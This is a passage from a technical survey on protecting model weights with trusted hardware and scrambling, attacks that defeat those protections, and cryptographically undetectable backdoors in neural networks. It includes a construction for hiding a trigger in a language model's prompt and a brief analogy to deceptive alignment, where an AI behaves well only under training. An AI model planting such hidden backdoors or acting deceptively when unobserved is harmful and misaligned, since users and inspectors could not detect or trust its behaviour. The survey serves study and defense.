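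The 2001 theorem does not apply directly here, because Axel no longer holds the whole program. In the theorem's attack, he ran the obfuscated $D$ on the obfuscated $C$. If part of $C$ is inside a chip that he cannot open, he can still run $C$ but has no complete description of it to give to $D$. A perfect chip makes virtual black-box security easy to achieve, since Doris can put the entire program inside it. Theorists have therefore asked how little the chip needs to do.

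Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky studied this question in work on software protection published between 1987 and 1996. Their chip is a processor with a secret key and a few registers. Everything else is stored encrypted in outside memory. The processor decrypts one cell at a time, works on it and writes back an encrypted result. Axel cannot read the cells, but he can see which addresses the processor visits. If the program looks up a name by binary search, the addresses show roughly where in the alphabet the name is.

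Reading the entire memory at every step would hide the addresses but take far too long. In one of Goldreich and Ostrovsky's faster methods, a processor with 10,000 memory cells adds 100 dummy cells, shuffles everything into a secret order and sets up a cache with room for 100 items. For each access, it reads through the whole cache. If the item it needs is missing, it fetches the item from the shuffled memory and adds it to the cache. Otherwise, it fetches an unused dummy. In both cases, Axel sees the processor read the whole cache and visit one random-looking cell that it has not visited since the last shuffle. After 100 accesses, the processor shuffles again. A layered version slows a program of $t$ steps by a factor of about $(\log t)^3$. Goldreich and Ostrovsky also had the processor tag each cell so that it would detect if Axel put back an old value.

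In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum managed with much simpler hardware. Their chip, a one-time memory, stores two keys, releases whichever one the user chooses and then destroys the other. Doris turns her program into a garbled circuit, using a technique invented by Andrew Yao. She assigns two random keys to every wire, one for the value 0 and one for 1. For each gate she publishes four ciphertexts, one for each combination of input bits. Each encrypts the correct output key under the two matching input keys. Someone with one key for each input wire can decrypt one ciphertext at every gate and so compute the program's output.

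For a 128-bit input, Doris supplies 128 one-time memories that hold the keys to the input wires. Axel can run the program on only one input of his choice. If one-way functions exist, one-time programs exist for every function, including those in the 2001 counterexample. They also limit the number of runs, which software alone cannot do.

This would be impractical for an AI model. If a small multiplication takes 100 gates and each gate takes 64 bytes, a single pass through a model with a billion weights would use more than 6 terabytes of ciphertexts. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's design would not save Doris time either, since it keeps data outside the chip but does all the computing inside. Weight scrambling moves the computing outside too. Ordinary encryption would stop the GPU from computing usefully with the weights, so the schemes use scrambling simple enough that the GPU can compute with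 the scrambled weights.

### What the scrambled columns reveal

Doris often starts from a public model and fine-tunes it on private data, which changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the public version of the small matrix has the columns $(2.9,\,2.2)$ and $(1.3,\,3.9)$, and Axel sees the scrambled columns $(5,\,20)$ and $(6,\,4)$. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, so he can match $(6,\,4)$ to the first public column and $(5,\,20)$ to the second. He shrinks each to the length of its public counterpart and gets $(3.03,\,2.02)$ and $(1.00,\,3.99)$, which are close to Doris's real columns, $(3,\,2)$ and $(1,\,4)$.

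In 2025 Pengli Wang and coauthors published an attack of this kind, ArrowMatch, together with a defense called ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak scales the columns, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each, and shuffles them. The added vector changes the columns' directions, which defeats ArrowMatch.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked five published schemes, including ArrowCloak, and a combination of all their techniques. Their attack, Collapse, takes advantage of the fact that many TEEs change their secrets from time to time. Axel records several scrambled versions of the same matrix and proceeds in three stages:

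1. *Line up the columns.* He takes 32 columns from each of two versions and computes the rank of all 64 together, meaning how many independent directions they contain. If each version has a mask of rank 2 and both blocks contain the same original columns, the rank is $32+2+2=36$. Each column that does not match adds 1. He exchanges columns until the rank drops to 36, then works out which column corresponds to which.
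2. *Remove the low-rank masks.* Each mask affects only two of the 768 dimensions. By comparing four versions, he can identify those dimensions and subtract the masks.
3. *Match the columns to the public model.* He does this by direction, as in the small example. He then estimates the scale factors, replaces entries that look masked with public ones, and fine-tunes the result on at most 1% as much task data as Doris used.

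The tests covered ten combinations of models and tasks, with models of 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. The average accuracies were:

| What Axel starts from | Scrambling method | Accuracy of his copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public model only (black-box baseline) | None | 62.5% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 90.6% |
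| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, shuffling | 90.3% |
| Combined scheme | All four techniques | 90.0% |
| Doris's real weights (white-box ceiling) | None | 91.1% |

Against the published schemes, Axel's copy was on average 1.45 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. With Doris's actual weights, the figure was 1.46, so the scrambling lowered his copy's accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

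The ratio is high partly because the baseline attacker had so little data. On one yes-or-no task, the baseline version of a Qwen model was right only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. More data would raise the baseline's accuracy and shrink both ratios. The attack also needs a public model to compare with, so a model that Doris trained from scratch would be harder to recover. Changing the secrets more often can help Axel by giving him more versions to compare.

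In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues recovered models protected by ArrowCloak from a single scrambled copy and the public base model, without querying the protected model or using task data. The masks that ArrowCloak adds all point in one direction, which singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, can find. Across six combinations of models and tasks, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

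Wang and coauthors had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the noisy linear equations problem behind several obfuscators in earlier sections. Proving this would require showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues explain that Wang's group instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble LWE, which does not show that the equations are hard to solve. The rewritten problem also lacks the uniformly random matrix and independent errors of real LWE.

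A mask with more directions makes the attack less useful. At rank 512 in a model with 768 dimensions, Liu and colleagues still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a yes-or-no task. However, the TEE needs about 786,000 multiplications per input row to remove such a mask from a 768-by-768 layer, more than the 590,000 it would need to compute the layer itself.

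Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns instead. In the small example, the TEE could use

$$W\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&9\\6&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither new column points in the same direction as an old one. The GPU returns $(16,\,41)$, and the TEE undoes the mixing with a few multiplications to get $(7,\,9)$. In a large layer, each scrambled column would combine only two original ones. Axel could try all 294,528 pairs among 768 public columns, but the full scheme also mixes the rows. Under the full scheme, the average accuracy of his copies fell to 62.2%, about the level of the black-box baseline. In one test, though, his copy was still 1.31 times as accurate as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues also did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme, so they do not claim that it is secure in general.

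### Amulet's claim of zero information

In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that their scrambled weights contain no information about the real ones. Zhou and colleagues published the Collapse attack nine months later but did not test or mention Amulet. The attack does not carry over directly, because Amulet mixes every column and every row with all the others.

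Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices:

$$\widetilde W_i=Q_{i-1}^{-1}\,W_i\,Q_i.$$

If the input to the first layer is $PXQ_0$, the layer computes

$$PXQ_0\cdot Q_0^{-1}W_1Q_1=P\,(XW_1)\,Q_1.$$

$Q_0$ cancels, and the output already has the mask that the second layer needs. The TEE therefore handles only the model's input and its final output. Between layers, a neural network applies functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. These functions do not work on numbers that have been mixed together, so Amulet temporarily replaces the mixing with a shuffle of an enlarged matrix. In tests, a protected model took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected one on the GPU, but it was 8 to 9 times faster than a model run entirely inside the TEE.

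Mao and colleagues state the security claim as $I(W;O)=0$, where $O$ is everything that Axel observes. This mutual information is zero only if seeing $O$ does not change the probability of any possible $W$. Their proof shows only that every $W$ remains possible, not that the probabilities stay the same.

A single weight $w$ shows the difference. Axel sees $ws/q$, where Amulet picks $s$ and $q$ at random between $-1$ and $1$. If $w=1$, the chance that the result is larger than 1,000 in absolute value is 1 in 2,000. If $w=1{,}000$, it is 1 in 2. A very large result is therefore strong evidence against $w=1$, though it does not rule it out.

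The argument also treats each layer separately, and Axel can combine them. In the attention blocks of a language model, Amulet gives him the matrices $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$, where $N$ and $S$ are secret. Multiplying them makes $S$ disappear:

$$N^{-1}W_vS\cdot S^{-1}W_oN=N^{-1}(W_vW_o)N.$$

A mask of this form does not change a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain vectors. Axel can therefore calculate the eigenvalues of $W_vW_o$ without knowing the secrets, so the mutual information is not zero. The eigenvalues alone do not give him the weights, though he could compare them with those of public models to find which one Doris started from. The theorem does not establish that Amulet is much harder to break than the schemes that need less computation, although it may be.

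### Attacks on the chip

All of these schemes fail if Axel can read the secrets inside the TEE. In 2025 KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers using an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. The board cost less than 50 euros.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, spent under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment to build an interposer for newer DDR5 memory. They exploited the fact that server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. When a program signs something, it looks up values in a table, and the choice of entries depends on its secret key. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of each entry, watched which ones the program read back, and used this to reconstruct the key.

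One key they recovered this way is used to certify that a machine has a genuine Intel TEE. Doris's server might send the decryption key for her model's weights only to machines with such a certificate. With the stolen certification key, Axel could sign a certificate for a computer with no protection, and her server would send him the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues similarly passed the check for NVIDIA's protected GPUs while running the work outside any TEE.

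Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its certificate. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's tags were designed to detect this kind of substitution, but server TEEs do not check whether data is current.

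*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for consumer computers resisted the 2025 attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write. Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors. *TEE Anchor* also says that machines in guarded data centers are safer, but this does not help Doris if her model is on Axel's phone.

Phone chips are vulnerable too. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports that the company's engineers deliberately caused faults in a recent phone processor and got it to run their code at the highest privilege level. In 2026 the same team found a flaw in MediaTek chips that let someone with a USB cable extract the keys to a phone's encrypted storage before Android started. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* reports the team's estimate that the flaw could affect 25% of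 Android phones. MobileSyrup (2026) reports that MediaTek sent fixes to phone makers in January. Neither demonstration involved model weights, but a TEE can keep secrets safe only if the processor it runs on is secure.

Better-protected chips cost more to attack. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a secret from a small Raspberry Pi processor with TrustZone. The attack used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and required damaging the chip's packaging. A hobbyist would not spend that much, but a competitor might if training a similar model cost more. Every customer has the same model, so the attack has to succeed on only one device.

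### Reading weights from power consumption

Axel can also try to learn the weights by measuring a device's power consumption, which depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing. He records the power use for many inputs, guesses the value of one weight, and calculates how the power use would have varied if the guess were right. He repeats this for other guesses and keeps the one that best fits the measurements. This method has long worked well against encryption keys, and several earlier studies used it to extract a few weights from neural networks.

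*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that extracting a whole model this way is much harder than those studies suggested. In simulations without measurement noise, fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Making a copy that matched the accuracy of an eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the paper's count, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, extracting even the first layer of a model took more than ten million recordings.

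Rounding is one reason. In the 16-bit format that many models use, neighboring numbers between 8 and 16 are $1/128$ apart. If a running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the power consumption is the same and Axel cannot distinguish the two. Deeper layers of a network also discard much of the variation in the input, which leaves him less to compare. Making an approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than recovering the exact weights, but was still not possible at realistic noise levels.

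These results do not make the keys in the TEE safer. If Doris's model arrives encrypted with AES, attacking the AES key may work better for Axel than attacking the weights.

### Copying a model from its outputs

Even with a perfect chip and perfect scrambling, Axel can give the model he bought many inputs, record its answers, and train another model to imitate them. Mao and colleagues don't count this among the attacks Amulet is meant to prevent, because it requires only that the model work normally.

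A large network is not known to be learnable in the exact sense of the opening section, but a competitor may need only an approximate copy. Sometimes an attacker can even recover the weights from the network's outputs. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the attacker works out the weights by finding these bends. Qaiss and colleagues point out that the efficient versions of this attack need very precise arithmetic and have worked only on fairly small or simple networks.

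In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and coauthors recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20 in queries. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next words, but it calculates all the scores from a much shorter list of numbers. If that list has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores lies in a 2,048-dimensional space, and an attacker can find that space by collecting somewhat more than 2,048 lists of scores.

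Doris can block this attack by having the TEE return only the final answer, as Amulet does, but Axel can still train a model on the answers. When a model runs on a company's server, the company can charge for each query and close suspicious accounts, but Axel can leave his own device running day and night. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one of a BERT model's 12 blocks took about 0.9 seconds to run with ArrowCloak, which comes to about 11 seconds for all 12. At that speed, he could label 67,000 sentences, the size of the full training set for one of their tasks, in about nine days.

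A TEE could limit the number of answers a customer gets from the model, and one-time memories could do the same without a TEE. But if making a good copy of the model takes 67,000 answers, a customer who uses it to sort 200 emails a day would reach that number in eleven months.

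## Hidden backdoors in neural networks

In the previous section Doris wanted to keep her weights secret. If she is dishonest, she may be happy to hand them over and hide only a dormant behavior. Suppose Axel runs a bank and hires her to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. He tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But Doris has built in a backdoor, and for a fee she tells applicants which unimportant digits to change so that the classifier approves their loan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example and proves that, for some kinds of models, the customer cannot discover such a backdoor even if he reads every weight.

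The impossibility theorem of 2001 does not rule out Doris's backdoor, because she needs much less than virtual black-box security. Axel may learn her method and all her numbers, as long as he cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Compute-and-compare obfuscation, described in the section on password checks, would also hide her trigger, but Axel could see that the program contains an obfuscated part.

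### What counts as undetectable

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier $h$. Doris's procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret backdoor key. With the key she can take any input $x$ and compute a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if for every efficient algorithm $A$ the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr|$$

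is negligible. For black-box undetectability, $A$ can only query the classifier. For white-box undetectability, $A$ receives the complete model and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out, the training data as well.

Like indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), this definition compares two programs, but here they compute different functions. It also guarantees that $\tilde h$ is about as accurate as $h$, since Axel could otherwise tell them apart by measuring their accuracy. Doris can hide a backdoor more easily if the honest procedure she has to imitate already produces strange-looking models.

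If Doris sells her service, she also has to worry that a customer could learn to alter inputs and compete with her. A backdoor guards against this if it is non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many pairs of original and altered inputs is no better at producing a new pair than someone who has only the model.

A simple backdoor fails on both counts. If Doris had the classifier look for a password in the last digits of the application, Axel would find the password in the code, and every customer who bought an altered application would know it too. Storing a hash instead would hide the password from Axel, but he would still see the check, and customers would still know the password.

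### Signatures for any model

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction replaces the password with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, only someone with the secret key can sign a new message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Doris adds a signature check to the classifier, using the important digits of an application as the message and the unimportant ones as the possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer she wants. Otherwise, it works as before.

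To approve an application, Doris signs its important digits and writes the signature over the unimportant ones. The signature is useless for any other application, so the backdoor is non-replicable. The construction works for every model and needs only one-way functions. Whether Axel had oracle access or the full code, he could not find an input on which the two classifiers differ without forging a signature. With the full code, however, he could see the signature check and ask what it was for. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some lattice-based signature checks fit into a network of only four layers, which would make the check less conspicuous, but they did not prove that it can be hidden. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) later extended the signature approach to image classification.

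Axel might train the model a little further in the hope of damaging any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Doris can prevent this too. By adding one layer and enlarging the network by a constant factor, she can build in enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output. The training gradient is then zero for every possible goal, so further training leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged, though Axel would presumably notice that his training did nothing.

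### Tampering only with the random numbers

Their second construction withstands white-box inspection, but only for a particular kind of model. Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, uses a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ are random, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws every entry of $g_i$ from a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution.

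Doris instead picks a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each product $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, if $g_i\cdot x+b_i=0.1$, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i\cdot s=3.5$, adding $s$ raises the sum to 3.6 and the cosine becomes $-0.81$. Since every term changes sign, so does the total, and a rejection becomes an approval. The vector $s$ can be short and mostly zeros. With one choice of parameters, she would change about ten numbers in an input of 10,000.

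Doris's vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors in every direction except that of $s$. Along $s$ they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers that nobody can see without knowing that direction. Detecting the layers means solving continuous learning with errors, a real-number version of the noisy equations problem. Continuous learning with errors is at least as hard as standard problems on arbitrary lattices, so the quantum algorithm of November 2026, which needs structured lattices, does not threaten it. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Its random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction with few nonzero entries, and finding that direction is a problem called sparse PCA.

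Doris follows the honest training procedure except in how she chooses her random numbers. Even if she gave Axel a cryptographic proof that she ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the backdoor would still be there. To prevent this, he would have to supply the random numbers himself or generate them jointly with her. That is feasible if he is only renting her computers, but harder if he also relies on her to decide how to train the model.

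This backdoor is replicable, because anyone who sees $x$ and $x'$ can subtract them to get $s$. It may also give Doris little power that others lack. Ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they misclassify. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

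### Hiding a backdoor with iO

Applying iO to a classifier with the signature backdoor does not directly hide the backdoor from white-box inspection. iO hides only the difference between programs that compute the same function, and the clean and backdoored classifiers give different answers on validly signed inputs. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* with the pseudorandom generator trick that protected Doris's public key in the section on iO.

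Doris first converts her network into a circuit $C$ by rounding each input to a fixed number of bits. If the network's output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, rounding to $k$ bits changes the output by at most $L/2^k$, which is about $10^{-8}$ for $L=10$ and $k=30$. She then picks a secret 128-bit seed $s^*$ and stores the 256-bit string $t=G(s^*)$, where $G$ is a pseudorandom generator. Her new circuit reads a string $r$ and a signature from the least significant bits of the input. If $G(r)=t$ and the signature is valid for the remaining bits, the circuit gives the output she wants, and otherwise it runs $C$. She obfuscates this circuit with iO and converts the result back into a neural network.

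As in the public-key proof, the first step replaces $t$ with a random 256-bit string that almost certainly no seed produces. No input can then activate the backdoor, so the backdoored circuit computes the same function as $C$, and iO hides which of the two circuits Doris obfuscated. This argument doesn't use the signature, which serves only to make the backdoor non-replicable.

The construction works for any way of training the original network, but Axel is only unable to tell two networks apart if both are obfuscated. Honest developers would therefore have to obfuscate their models with iO as well. If only Doris used it, her network would be immediately recognizable as a huge collection of logic gates. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to use iO to protect their intellectual property and training data, but nobody can currently run it on a program of that size.

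Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models. A prompt has no unimportant digits, so Doris would hide the trigger in the text, for example by choosing which words contain a typo. The model she delivers contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the trigger switches between them. The proof assumes that a suitable way of hiding messages in text exists, and it leaves open whether the backdoor is non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

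### A backdoor that more computing power does not reveal

The white-box results so far depend on Axel having limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that is hard to detect even with unlimited time, in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- *A random first layer.* The first layer multiplies the input by an $m\times n$ matrix of Gaussian random numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and training never changes this matrix.
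- *Well-behaved later layers.* The rest of the network neither magnifies nor shrinks differences too much. Technically, it is bi-Lipschitz.
- *Discrete inputs.* Each input is a list of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Doris picks a random list $z$ of $n$ plus and minus ones and builds the matrix $A$ around it. She draws each row from the Gaussian distribution and corrects it slightly so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. With $n=784$, the product is typically about 28 before the correction. Spread over 784 entries, the correction changes each by about 0.036, while the entries themselves have a typical size of 1. Now, for any input $x$,

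$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

and because the later layers cannot magnify the small difference, the network gives almost the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$.

Unlimited computing power helps Axel little because honestly generated matrices have such vectors too. There are $2^n$ lists of signs, and if $m$ is much smaller than $n$, some of these lists will by chance make the entries in every row almost cancel. Finding such a list for a given matrix is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Doris doesn't have to search because she chooses the vector before the matrix.

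Her matrices are not distributed exactly like honest ones, because the method slightly favors matrices that have many such vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the most that the probability of a particular test result can differ between the two cases, for any test, however slow. They prove that this distance is $\tilde O(\sqrt{m/n})$, where the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and $m=1{,}000$, it is about 3%, ignoring constants too, so someone deciding between two equally likely cases would be right at most about 52% of the time. This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they found an efficient test that nearly achieves it.

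To measure what Doris gains, they compare the smallest output difference that an efficient attacker without $z$ can find between any two inputs with the largest difference between $x$ and $x+z$. This ratio, the strength of the backdoor, is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the same example, $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{1000}$.

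However, Doris can only alter an input and have the network treat it as almost unchanged. She cannot make the network give an answer of her choice. Her change could cause a false match in a system that compares images, but the altered image always differs from the original by the same pattern, so she cannot make two arbitrary images match. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible.

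The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small gray images of clothing. The network had a frozen $256\times784$ first layer and turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar images close together. A simple classifier using these embeddings labeled about 89% of images correctly, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model. In the embedding, the backdoored image of an ankle boot was much closer to the original than another random boot was. But at this size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees little. The demonstration confirms that the backdoor works, but how well it is hidden at this scale remains open.

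In a separate test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted vector produced an output of length $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best of three search methods found a vector whose output had length 0.03. The ratio is almost 200 million, far more than the theorem allows for a matrix that is statistically close to an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect such strong backdoors, but they have not proved it.

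An honest Doris could use the same method to prove that she trained a model. She keeps $z$ secret and reveals it only if someone else claims the model. A judge runs the model on $z$ and on an input of all zeros and checks that the outputs are nearly the same. Nobody else could have found such a vector efficiently. The proof works only once because it reveals $z$, though Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that she could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof.

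The theorem does not cover a pirate who alters the copy. Adding random numbers of about 0.001 to the first-layer weights of a model with 784 inputs raises each entry of $Az$ from almost zero to about 0.03. A strict check would then fail, but the model would probably work as well as before.

### How close this comes to ordinary models

Each white-box construction imitates a particular kind of honest model:

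| Construction | Honest models it imitates | Undetectable with full weights | A buyer can reuse the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any | Not proved | No |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosines | Yes | Yes |
| iO | Any network, after obfuscation with iO | Yes | No |
| Random first layer | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Yes, up to a small statistical difference | Yes |
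| Sparse Backdoor | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Yes, if sparse PCA is hard | Yes |

The last construction comes closest to models people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier, such as a ResNet-18 or a Vision Transformer. They add a faint signal along secret directions to some of the weights in its final layers and cover it with Gaussian noise. A small change to an image then sends a signal through these layers to the class the attacker has chosen. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

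The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has only the added noise. An honest developer normally has no reason to add this noise, and if the original is public, Axel can see that someone has changed the weights. The backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the noisy copies compute the same function as the original. If so, anyone who knows the original's accuracy could detect the backdoor from the drop. This weakens the guarantee for models of the size tested, but it does not contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as the layers grow.

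None of these theorems covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) extends cryptographic backdoors to modern classifiers. It also discusses an earlier backdoor for transformer language models that nobody can trigger without the secret, even with the full weights. This property is weaker than undetectability, because an inspector may still be able to see that the backdoor exists. The lack of a theorem for ordinary language models reflects the limits of what theorists can prove. A company could still plant a backdoor in one by training it on suitable examples, and no theorem implies that an inspector would find it.

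### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Even if Axel can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, he may be able to recognize a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
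2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which. He can read all the code.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it along with both functions, she could make the functions look equally normal, and the defender could not tell which one was clean.

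With unlimited computing time, defense is exactly as hard as learning. Both depend on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A class with a larger $d$ takes more examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of $1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ and one half. The defender is therefore almost certain to win if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

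The defender trains a replacement. He runs the suspicious model on random inputs, learns a new function from its answers, and checks whether the function and the model agree on the input he was given. He uses only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, so the backdoor is unlikely to change the answer on any of them. He repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote. If $d=1{,}000$ and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, he fails about once in a million games, up to a constant factor.

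An efficient defender can still use this method for any class that it can learn efficiently. But learning is not always necessary. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. They also found a much faster defense for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer, and the defender only has to count those tests.

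Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may affect at most one input in $2^{60}$. If $f$ reaches its answer on $x^*$ after $p$ questions and $f^*$ after $q$, the two trees disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions, which is at least one input in $2^{p+q}$. So $p+q$ must be at least 60, and one of the trees must take at least 30 questions. The clean tree takes that many on a random input with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, about one in a million, so an input that takes 30 or more questions is almost certainly a trigger.

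If iO and one-way functions exist, no such shortcut exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. To insert the backdoor, she punctures its key at the trigger $x^*$, writes the wrong answer for $x^*$ into the program and obfuscates the result. If she wrote in the right answer instead, the program would compute the same function as the original, so iO would hide the change. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right answer from the wrong one. An efficient defender can therefore do no better than guess whether the program has a backdoor, even if he is given the trigger.

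Neural networks can compute whatever circuits can, so no efficient defense works for every network. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces networks this hard to defend. Circuits with few layers fall between decision trees and general circuits. They can be too hard to learn, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether they can be defended.

The game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. In deceptive alignment, nobody picks the trigger at random, and a replacement model trained in a similar way might learn the same deception. But a developer who is suspicious of her own model has its full training history, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit example, the original key would expose the trigger at once.

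### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Axel could also treat every model as if it had a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The most common method of removing a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor in some models but not reliably in others. Another method, analyzed in the 2022 paper, is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered versions of the input. This removes any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the alterations do. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers for every input near the one they care about. Larger alterations would stop the attacker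 but also make the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model on random inputs, rather than ones near the input in question, and calculate the answer from the results. Suppose Axel knows that the correct answers follow a straight line and wants the answer for 10, where Doris may have planted a wrong one. He asks about 4 and 7 instead and gets 11 and 17. The line through these points gives 23 at 10. Doris can't spoil many random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, so Axel can repeat this with other points and take the median, though he won't learn whether there was a backdoor.

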